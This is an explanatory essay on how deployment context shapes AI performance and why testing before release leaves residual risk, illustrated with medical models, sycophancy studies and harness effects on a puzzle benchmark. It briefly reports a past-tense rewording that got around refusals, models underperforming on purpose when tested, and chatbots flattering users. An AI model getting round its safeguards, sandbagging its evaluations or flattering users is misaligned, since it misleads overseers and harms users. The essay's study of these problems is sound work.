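# Why AI performance depends on context and why testing before deployment cannot remove all risk

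## What deployment context and residual risk mean

Developers test an artificial intelligence (AI) system before releasing it, but how well it then works, and how it fails, depends on its *deployment context*: what people ask of it, who they are, which tools it can use, its surroundings and how serious the consequences could be. Testers can try out only some of these circumstances in advance. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the developer has tested the system and added safeguards. *Deployment* covers any real use, whether by the developer's own staff, a few selected customers or the public, so residual risk begins to matter before a public launch.

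### Model, system and context

A *model* is the trained network, a program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and computes an answer. People rarely use a model alone. They usually use a *system*, which also includes the model's standing instructions, its tools, the screen people type into and the filters that block some requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, makes a similar distinction. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also counts the human operators and their organisation as part of the deployed system, because when several agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision) work alongside one another and people, effects appear that a test of the model alone cannot reveal. When each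 output becomes the input to the next step, the variation that testers measured in single answers no longer describes the variation across the whole chain.

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to lose ten kilos by the summer, and it replies with a moderate daily calorie deficit and a plan for stepping on the scales each morning. For a healthy, overweight adult this is ordinary advice. For a seventeen-year-old recovering from anorexia, the same words from the same model could help to bring on a relapse. The parts of the context that make the difference are:

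- the inputs: the question as typed, its language, and what it leaves out;
- the users: their age, health and knowledge, and whether they mean well;
- the tools and settings: whether the system can search the web or remember last month's conversation about the illness, and what instructions the company running the app has given it;
- the surroundings: whether a parent, a doctor or nobody else sees the answer;
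- the stakes: how much harm follows if the advice is wrong and the person acts on it.

A workplace context needs a more detailed description. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) lists workflows, constraints, incentives, institutional norms and likely variants of use.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much the safety of an AI model's answer depends on the user. They put general questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts, to three leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Professionals in healthcare and finance invented client profiles of low, medium and high vulnerability. Another AI model then scored the answers on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once for a client with one of these profiles. The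 answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user, but the same answers scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients and 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable.

Real users often explain their situation, so the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question. They chose either facts that professionals thought relevant or facts that users said they would disclose. Neither choice fully closed the gap. The exact numbers deserve little weight because no human experts checked the scores, the clients were hypothetical, and an AI judge given a profile full of debts and illnesses may mark down almost any answer. The direction of the gap is more believable, since it held for all three models and in both subjects.

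Findings like these bear on a dispute about whether safety is a property of the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepted several of their points but objected to the blanket claim. It argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the context, and that the skill lies in choosing the right level for each. Spelling out what risk consists of removes much of the disagreement.

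### Risk as a sum over contexts

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For a system with many uses it helps to add how often each use comes up, and to write the whole as a sum:

$$R = \sum_{c} f(c) \sum_{m} p(m \mid c)\, s(m, c)$$

Here $c$ runs over the contexts and $m$ over the *failure modes*, the distinct ways the system goes wrong. The term $f(c)$ is how often context $c$ occurs in a given period, such as a month; $p(m \mid c)$ is the probability of failure $m$ each time that context occurs; and $s(m, c)$ is how bad that failure is there, on a common scale of harm. Then $R$ is the expected harm over that period.

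In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers a million health questions a month. Of these, 950,000 come from people for whom a bad answer does little damage. The system fails them once in 10,000 answers, and each failure counts as 1 unit of harm. The other 50,000 come from people in fragile health, whom the system fails once in 500 answers, at 20 units of harm per failure. The large group contributes 95 units and the small group 2,000. A tester who looked only at the overall failure rate would see about one bad answer in 5,000 and might feel reassured, although 5% of the questions account for about 95% of the harm. If the fragile group asked 10% of the questions instead, the expected harm would nearly double, from 2,095 units to 4,090, with no change to the model.

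A change to the model can lower $p$ in every context at once, which supports the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. But it leaves $f$ and much of $s$ roughly unchanged, which is closer to what they argue.

Tests before release are at their best with $p$. If the testers can reproduce a context and know which failure to look for, they can run the system many times and count. (Very small probabilities need very large counts, a matter of statistics that has its own difficulties.)

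The frequencies $f$ are harder to estimate. A developer can study how people used an earlier product, but people find new uses for a new capability, and no record of those uses exists. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes its cases from automated driving, lists four ways an evaluation of a deployed system can fail. Two of them concern $f$: the evaluators have not defined the exposure, or the domain of use differs from the one their claim covers. A count of bad events means little without the number of occasions on which one could have happened.

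Evaluators can only partly judge the severity of a harm before deployment. Experts can judge beforehand how bad a wrong drug dose would be, but they can judge much less well whether anyone will act on it, because that depends on people. Holmes and colleagues work through the case of a publicly owned railway that wants software to rank applicants for safety-critical control-room jobs. The software influences recruiters through its scores and through which applications appear at the top of the screen, since a recruiter short of time may never scroll down. A developer can test the ranking on old applications, but to learn how far recruiters defer to it, the railway has to observe them using it, or at least run a trial with real recruiters under real time pressure. The case is an illustration, not a field result, but the distinction between what evaluators can infer from a model's outputs and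 what they must observe in use applies widely.

Another difficulty is that the sum runs over all contexts and failure modes, but a tester can only estimate the three terms for those somebody has thought of. The rest enter the estimate as zero, and estimating the known ones more accurately does not fix this.

The sum is also an average, so one catastrophe and a million nuisances can give the same $R$. Because a single model serves all the contexts, one flaw can cause failures in many of them on the same day. Anyone mainly worried about disaster should look at the worst terms separately as well as at the total.

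### Why some risk remains at release

The case for expecting residual risk fits into four premises and a conclusion.

1. How a system performs, and how it fails, depends on the context of use.
2. Nobody can list all the contexts of use before release, or reproduce all those on the list.
3. Some failures are so rare that a test of feasible size will probably miss them.
4. Use itself changes the contexts, so even a complete list would go out of date.
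5. Therefore some risk remains at release, and nobody knows exactly how much.

The contexts in which an AI system will be used are easier to list for some systems than for others. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe how traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car within an operational design domain, meaning the road layouts, speed limits, weather and other conditions in which it is to drive. That list may be long, but it is limited. Work on the safety of general-purpose models typically looks beyond any one application, to matters such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A chatbot that will discuss anything has no comparable list of contexts. Evaluators often respond by picking a typical one, and *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes this for collapsing the variety of real users into a single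 "use case".

Tests also miss some failures simply because they are rare. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will almost certainly not appear in ten thousand trials, however realistic the trials are.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) names three ways that a system's context can change with use: the data it receives may shift over time, people may change their behaviour in response to its outputs, and new or unintended uses may appear, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. People's behaviour changes, for example, when they come to rely on a system. Someone who checks every answer in the first week may check none by the sixth month. The same error then does more harm, and a test that lasts an afternoon cannot detect this change.

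The argument does not need every premise to hold. Rare failures alone would leave some risk, and so would an incomplete list of contexts if context affects performance. But the argument supports only a weak conclusion, because it does not establish the size of the remaining risk, which could be trivial. A similar conclusion holds for kettles and airliners. General-purpose AI differs mainly in that its remaining risk is much harder to quantify. Bengio and colleagues point out that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

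Testing is still useful. It helps developers find failures while they are easier to fix, and it replaces some of the guesses in the sum with estimates. Test results also change decisions. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In such cases testing reduces risk indirectly, by leading developers to add safeguards.

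The conclusion that some risk always remains does not justify release either, because it is as true of a reckless launch as of a careful one. A developer can also wait, withhold the system or start with a small group of users. Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk depends on values and alternatives, which the four premises do not settle. At present, developers largely make that judgment themselves. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

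### The evaluation gap

Besides leaving things out, tests mislead about what they cover. The *evaluation gap* is the difference between what tests show before a system's release and what happens when it is used. Bengio and colleagues treat this gap as one of the central problems of the field. They say that test performance does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be, and they attribute the gap to three limits.

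Many tests do not measure what they are meant to measure. A *benchmark*, a standard set of scored tasks, may use multiple-choice questions that a model can answer through shortcuts, so the score overstates the model's ability. Scores can also understate ability, since models in some experiments have performed below their real ability when tested.

Even a sound test score may not predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms surface only during deployment, which goes a little too far, because the researchers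 found these errors in an experiment. The study is stronger evidence against relying on standard benchmarks than against testing in general. In their other example, which is closer to practice, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting. They do not report how often this happened.

Finally, there are failure modes that nobody anticipated. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers found that putting a request into the past tense, asking how people *did* something rather than how to do it, could get round the refusal. This is easy to test for now, but nobody could test for it before someone thought of it. Bengio and colleagues warn that an absence of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low, especially where the *red team*, the people who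 attack a system to find its weaknesses, had little time or access.

The leading laboratories have had these problems too. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 in their own evaluation programmes, and gives a general reason to expect more. Developers do not understand a model's internal workings well enough to predict what it will do, so they mostly observe how it responds to selected inputs, which cannot cover every input it might receive.

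### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, described its general form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

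Bengio and colleagues describe a problem close to Collingridge's, which they call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts on AI too early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. Collingridge was writing about the social consequences of whole technologies, so his argument applies only loosely to the failure rate of a single product. But a developer deciding whether to release a product faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale, because most of the information it lacks can come only from use.

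Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless, and the rest of his work is largely about ways of living with the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with that work. He recommended keeping several technical options open, so that nobody depends on a single one, and favouring technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes. He also wanted decisions to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can discover an error and reverse it without ruinous cost. Errors are easier to correct in a system of many small units than in one with a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

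AI systems differ a good deal by that standard. A company that runs a model on its own servers can widen access in steps and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, though withdrawing it gets harder once customers rely on it for their work. A developer that makes an open-weight release, publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download, cannot take the model back.

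## How performance changes with the place and the population

Some of the clearest evidence that performance depends on context comes from medicine, because hospitals usually find out later which patients were ill and can compare that with what a model predicted. Most of the models studied do one narrow task. They take an X-ray or a patient's records and score how likely the patient is to have a particular condition. Their failures are easier to count than a chatbot's, which also depend on how people use it.

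### What can differ between two places

Developers typically split a collection of cases at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. The score shows how well the model will do on similar cases. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the training or test data and the data the system receives in use.

Let $x$ stand for the input, such as a chest X-ray, and $y$ for the truth, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The probability of meeting a particular X-ray together with a particular truth splits in two ways:

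$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

The middle expression multiplies how common such an X-ray is by the chance that a patient with that X-ray has pneumonia. The one on the right multiplies how common pneumonia is by the chance that a pneumonia patient produces that X-ray. Any of these terms can change in a new place.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change: $P(x)$ is different, but $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, imagine a targeting system that its evaluators test on land in a temperate zone and the military then uses at sea in the tropics or near deserts. Dust clouds may be rare in the test and common in use. If the model errs at a rate $e(x)$ on inputs of type $x$, its overall error rate in the new place is

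$$\sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x)\, e(x)$$

Suppose a model misreads 5% of sharp photographs and 30% of blurred ones. It would misread 7.5% of a test set in which 10% of the photographs are blurred, but 17.5% of the photographs in a clinic where half are blurred.

In *prevalence shift*, which statisticians often call label shift, the outcome becomes more or less frequent, so $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. For example, more patients may have pneumonia, but its signs are the same as before.

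In *concept shift*, the relation between input and outcome, $P(y \mid x)$, changes. The same X-ray then has a different correct answer, perhaps because two hospitals define a disease differently.

The type of shift affects what a tester can work out without visiting the new place. For covariate shift or prevalence shift, a tester who knows the new mix of inputs or the new frequency of the disease can in principle correct the old result by reweighting it, as long as the old test included enough cases of every type. Reweighting cannot correct for concept shift, and the inputs may look exactly as they did before, so somebody has to collect true outcomes at the new place. Hospitals also tend to differ in several of these ways at once, so a tester can seldom be sure that reweighting is enough.

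### The same detector in two populations

Prevalence shift has the largest effect on a number that matters a great deal to the people using a detector: the share of its alarms that are right, or *positive predictive value* (PPV). Let $\pi$ be the share of people with the condition. *Sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of them that the detector catches, and *specificity*, $t$, is the share of healthy people it leaves alone. Then

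$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1 - t)(1 - \pi)}$$

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a site where 200 of 1,000 people have the condition, it raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones among the 800 people without the condition, so about 69% of its alarms are correct. At a second site, where only 10 of 1,000 people have the condition, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 8% are correct. Staff at the second site may well conclude that the detector is broken and start to ignore it.

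Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on NIH images and set its alarm threshold at each site to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. It correctly cleared a similar share of the images without pneumonia at the two larger sites, 25% at the NIH and 21% at Mount Sinai. But because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images, 40% of the alarms there were correct, compared with 1.5% at the NIH.

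Flagging every patient at Mount Sinai would have been right 34% of the time, so the network's 40% was only a small improvement. In both places, a flag from the network raised the odds of pneumonia by only about a quarter. Nearly all of the difference between the two places came from the patients and the labels.

### Shortcuts

Because PPV depends heavily on prevalence, researchers usually compare models by the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), which does not change when only prevalence changes. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

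Zech and colleagues found that, by this measure, networks often did worse outside the institution where they were trained. The network trained at the NIH scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Neither showed a significant drop in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

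When the researchers trained a network on both hospitals together, it scored 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. It scored much higher, 0.931, on a pooled test of new patients from the two hospitals, then 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled test measured how well the network ranked sick patients above healthy ones. Most of the sick patients came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones from the NIH, so the network could rank many pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, scored 0.861.

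The researchers trained a neural network to identify which of the two hospitals an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the test images. It used features from all over the image, including a metal token that technicians place in the corner.

In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has no dependable connection with it elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. These marks record a doctor's judgment, so they would often be missing when the model was used to help make that judgment. Zech and colleagues warn of a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, and a network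 may learn to detect the tube. It would then miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated.

Zech and colleagues tested whether unequal prevalence encouraged the pneumonia shortcut by building five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group overall, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network trained on that group scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the network scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who saw only the pooled scores would have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough, but the pattern held in all four unbalanced groups.

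### Models that tie on the test

In the pooled pneumonia data, the shortcut improved the test score, so training pushed any network towards it. D'Amour and colleagues identify a different problem, which they call *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models with nearly equal test scores. If $R_P(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ on data like the test data, and $R_Q(f)$ its average error in the place of use, then it may happen that

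$$R_P(f_1) \approx R_P(f_2) \quad \text{but} \quad R_Q(f_1) \neq R_Q(f_2)$$

The test gives no reason to prefer $f_1$ to $f_2$, and which of them the developer ends up with is partly luck.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast an infected person passes the disease on and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. The early case counts determine only this difference, so different values of $\beta$ and $D$ can fit them equally well. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 20$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day. But under the standard equations, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak with the shorter illness, and about 58% with the longer one. To tell which is right, researchers would need another kind of information, such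 as how long patients stay infectious, rather than more precise early counts.

To test whether this happens with neural networks, the researchers trained a standard image classifier 50 times on the same images, changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made during training. The 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the test images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's rank on the ordinary test was a poor guide to its rank on the damaged images. A larger network, pretrained on far more data, was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy also varied more across seeds on damaged images than on ordinary ones.

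Pixelating a picture this badly is an artificial test. The medical examples are closer to real use:

- Ten networks for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, differed only in random starting values. Their scores varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera.
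- A thousand versions of a genetic score for pressure inside the eye performed about equally well on a mainly British population. They differed only in which of several near-interchangeable genetic markers they used. Among "non-British" participants their performance varied much more, and the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135.

The retinal comparison shows that two models can look identical to their developer and behave differently at a new clinic. It used 287 images from the unfamiliar camera, and the paper does not show that the differences would have harmed anyone. An underspecified procedure can still produce a sound model without any loss on the ordinary test, but the developer needs an additional test, built around the intended use, to tell the good models from the bad.

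Other problems arise before the model receives an image. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a retinopathy-screening system in Thai clinics and found that room lighting and the internet connection affected how well screening worked. Tests on stored photographs miss these problems because someone has already managed to take and upload each one.

### A sepsis model at many hospitals

The networks in these experiments were mostly research models, but hundreds of American hospitals have used a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released it in 2018. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a simple shortage of data is unlikely to explain the weak predictive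 power that researchers later reported.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. About 12% of the alerted patients had sepsis.

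Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, attributed the discrepancy to definitions and said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. Part of the gap is therefore a concept shift, because the two groups measured the model against different outcomes. But hospitals wanted warnings about patients whose sepsis doctors had not yet recognised, which is nearer to what the Michigan team measured.

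*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other validations of this first version produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest was worse than Michigan's result and slightly worse than chance.

Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital system can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. To compare the four, they chose the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

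| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (score from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the developer's claim and independent results has narrowed a good deal. Epic's own figures for the revised model were 0.83 to 0.86, close to or below what the four systems found. The old model, which ran silently alongside the new one, scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. The difference between the best and worst sites also shrank, from 0.19 with the old model to 0.10 with the new one.

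The difference is still large for a model that every site had adjusted. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which by itself would make Michigan's alerts more likely to be correct. But they were less likely to be correct, because the model gave many more false alarms there. Wong and colleagues suggest that Michigan and Oregon have more complicated patients because they are specialist referral centres, and that sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with. If so, both $P(y)$ and $P(x \mid y)$ differ between the sites, and the formula for prevalence shift would not have predicted these results.

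The improvement may be smaller than it appears. The developer and evaluators now use the same definition of sepsis, which removes one source of disagreement without improving the model. That definition also counts only patients for whom staff ordered both cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the measured accuracy, though sepsis rates did not rise after the new model arrived. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. This exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

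Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, kept the scores hidden from clinicians to avoid the influence of alerts. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine acute-care hospitals in Massachusetts, had trained the revised model on about 250,000 of its own past encounters. The researchers then recorded the model's predictions for 198,494 new encounters. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition used in training, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two others that American health agencies use.

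Performance also varied within the group. For predictions of sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall AUROC was as high as 0.89 in large part because of the same pooling effect as in the pneumonia test. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the patients who did. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are harder to rank, the AUROC was 0.75.

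### Whether more varied data or local retraining solves the problem

Developers can reduce these problems by training on data from many places or retraining the model at each one. More varied data can expose the model to more types of camera and weaken a shortcut that works in only some of the places. In the pneumonia study, the network trained on two hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, 0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756 for the others, although the intervals overlap. Local retraining can fit the model to a hospital's own patients, records and definition of the disease. The results for Epic's revised model are consistent with a benefit from local retraining. But all five health systems in the two 2026 studies trained or adjusted the model locally, so the studies cannot show how much of the improvement came from that and how much from the better design.

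Variety in the data can also do harm. The pneumonia shortcut existed because the researchers combined data from two hospitals with very different rates of disease. Balancing those rates removed the shortcut, but someone first had to suspect the problem and know which variable to balance. Kroll and Berzins similarly argue that evaluators need to know the field to break results down into the subgroups that matter.

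Training at a single hospital does not eliminate shortcuts either. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia rates in the two departments were 33% and 41%. A model trained only on Mount Sinai's patients could therefore learn to use the scanner to predict pneumonia, and it might make errors if the hospital moved a machine. Performance can also fall on new data from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a model for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays scored 0.76 on the collection its developers had used and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second collection dated from almost a year later, and changes over time can themselves reduce performance.

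Underspecification is another, less obvious reason why each hospital has to test the model it will use. Retraining produces a new model, and can produce different models even from identical data. Once each hospital has its own version, a good result in Ohio is evidence about the training procedure, but only indirect evidence about the version running in Oregon.

A hospital also has to choose a threshold. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while Emory could catch the same share with a threshold of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%, and it could not have known how many fewer without looking at its own patients.

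A useful local check therefore works much as Mass General Brigham's did. The hospital runs the final version silently, compares its scores with what happened to the patients, and looks at each type of ward separately before setting a threshold. A hospital very similar to one where the model has already done well could reasonably start with a smaller check. Small hospitals have difficulty finding enough cases. The two smallest rural hospitals in the Massachusetts group had a combined 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, about nine a month each, so one of them alone would need most of a year to collect 100.

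## How users, tools and settings change a general-purpose model's performance

Two people who use the same general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, on the same day may get very different results. Users can type whatever they like, and companies build the model into products with different instructions, tools and training. A sepsis model, by contrast, receives much the same kind of record in every hospital and turns it into a score.

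A general-purpose model's performance in use depends on the wording of the request, the system's standing instructions, any further training, the length of the conversation, the tools and memory available, the computing time, and the person who acts on the answer. Each can raise or lower performance, and the effect of one often depends on the others.

### The wording of the request

A language model computes its answer from all the text it receives, so a passing remark in the prompt can change its diagnosis. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* compared five chatbots on radiology cases involving the mouth, jaws and face, with 200 answers from each chatbot for each of three kinds of prompt. (*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.) ChatGPT gave the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time with neutral wording, 43.5% with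 a misleading cue and 28.5% with an authoritative cue. The authoritative cue also lowered the accuracy of Gemini, Grok and Claude by between 19 and 32.5 percentage points.

Such cues are common in practice, since a referral letter may well contain a colleague's mistaken guess. A test that uses only neutral cases will overstate how well a chatbot performs on those letters, and it may also rank chatbots in the wrong order. With neutral wording, Gemini scored 65.0% and Grok 58.5%, but with the authoritative cue, Gemini scored 32.5% and Grok 39.5%. The intervals around these scores overlap, so the change in ranking could be due to chance, but the drop in each chatbot's score is too large to be.

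### Instructions and further training

A company that wants a friendlier chatbot can write a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried both in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Bengio and colleagues use this study of warm models to illustrate the evaluation gap.

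The researchers collected real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer tone, while trying to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open-weight models, all from 2024 or early 2025, on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

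The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 on the medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is London"). The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above its average for plain questions.

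Any fine-tuning might damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The effect on these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. This makes warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, the likely cause.

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on a broad multiple-choice benchmark and a set of mathematics problems, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower than its original on the multiple-choice benchmark. They also refused harmful requests about as often. But the question sets that revealed the errors are popular benchmarks too, so a developer who reran the medical questions after the training would have seen part of the problem before release. Standard question sets don't include users who are sad or mistaken, however, and the warm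 models did worst with those users.

Putting the same request for warmth into the system prompts of three models had weaker and less consistent effects, but one model's performance still fell by up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs. A company building an app can quickly add such an instruction after the model's developer has finished testing. Developers can also misjudge tone, as OpenAI did with a 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

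### Long conversations, tools and the harness

The software around a model, called its *harness* or scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, so in a long conversation the harness has to drop or condense the oldest parts. If the harness drops the message in which a user mentioned an allergy, the model will answer as though the user had never mentioned it.

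Some of the clearest measurements of these effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. Models are scored on how many moves they need compared with human players, so slow progress lowers the score.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model to the official harness. The model produces private reasoning before each move, and the harness discarded it afterwards. The model still received a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest entries.

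OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletions with *compaction*, which summarises older material to make room. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The company has an interest in higher scores. It also does not give a separate figure for each setting, so the experiment cannot show how much the deletions alone hurt performance in long games.

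ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, as OpenAI's products do.

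ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare companies like for like, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. The two headline scores also used different amounts of reasoning, so comparing the full results is fairer. The full results cover ARC Prize's semi-private games, and the dollar amounts are the cost of each run.

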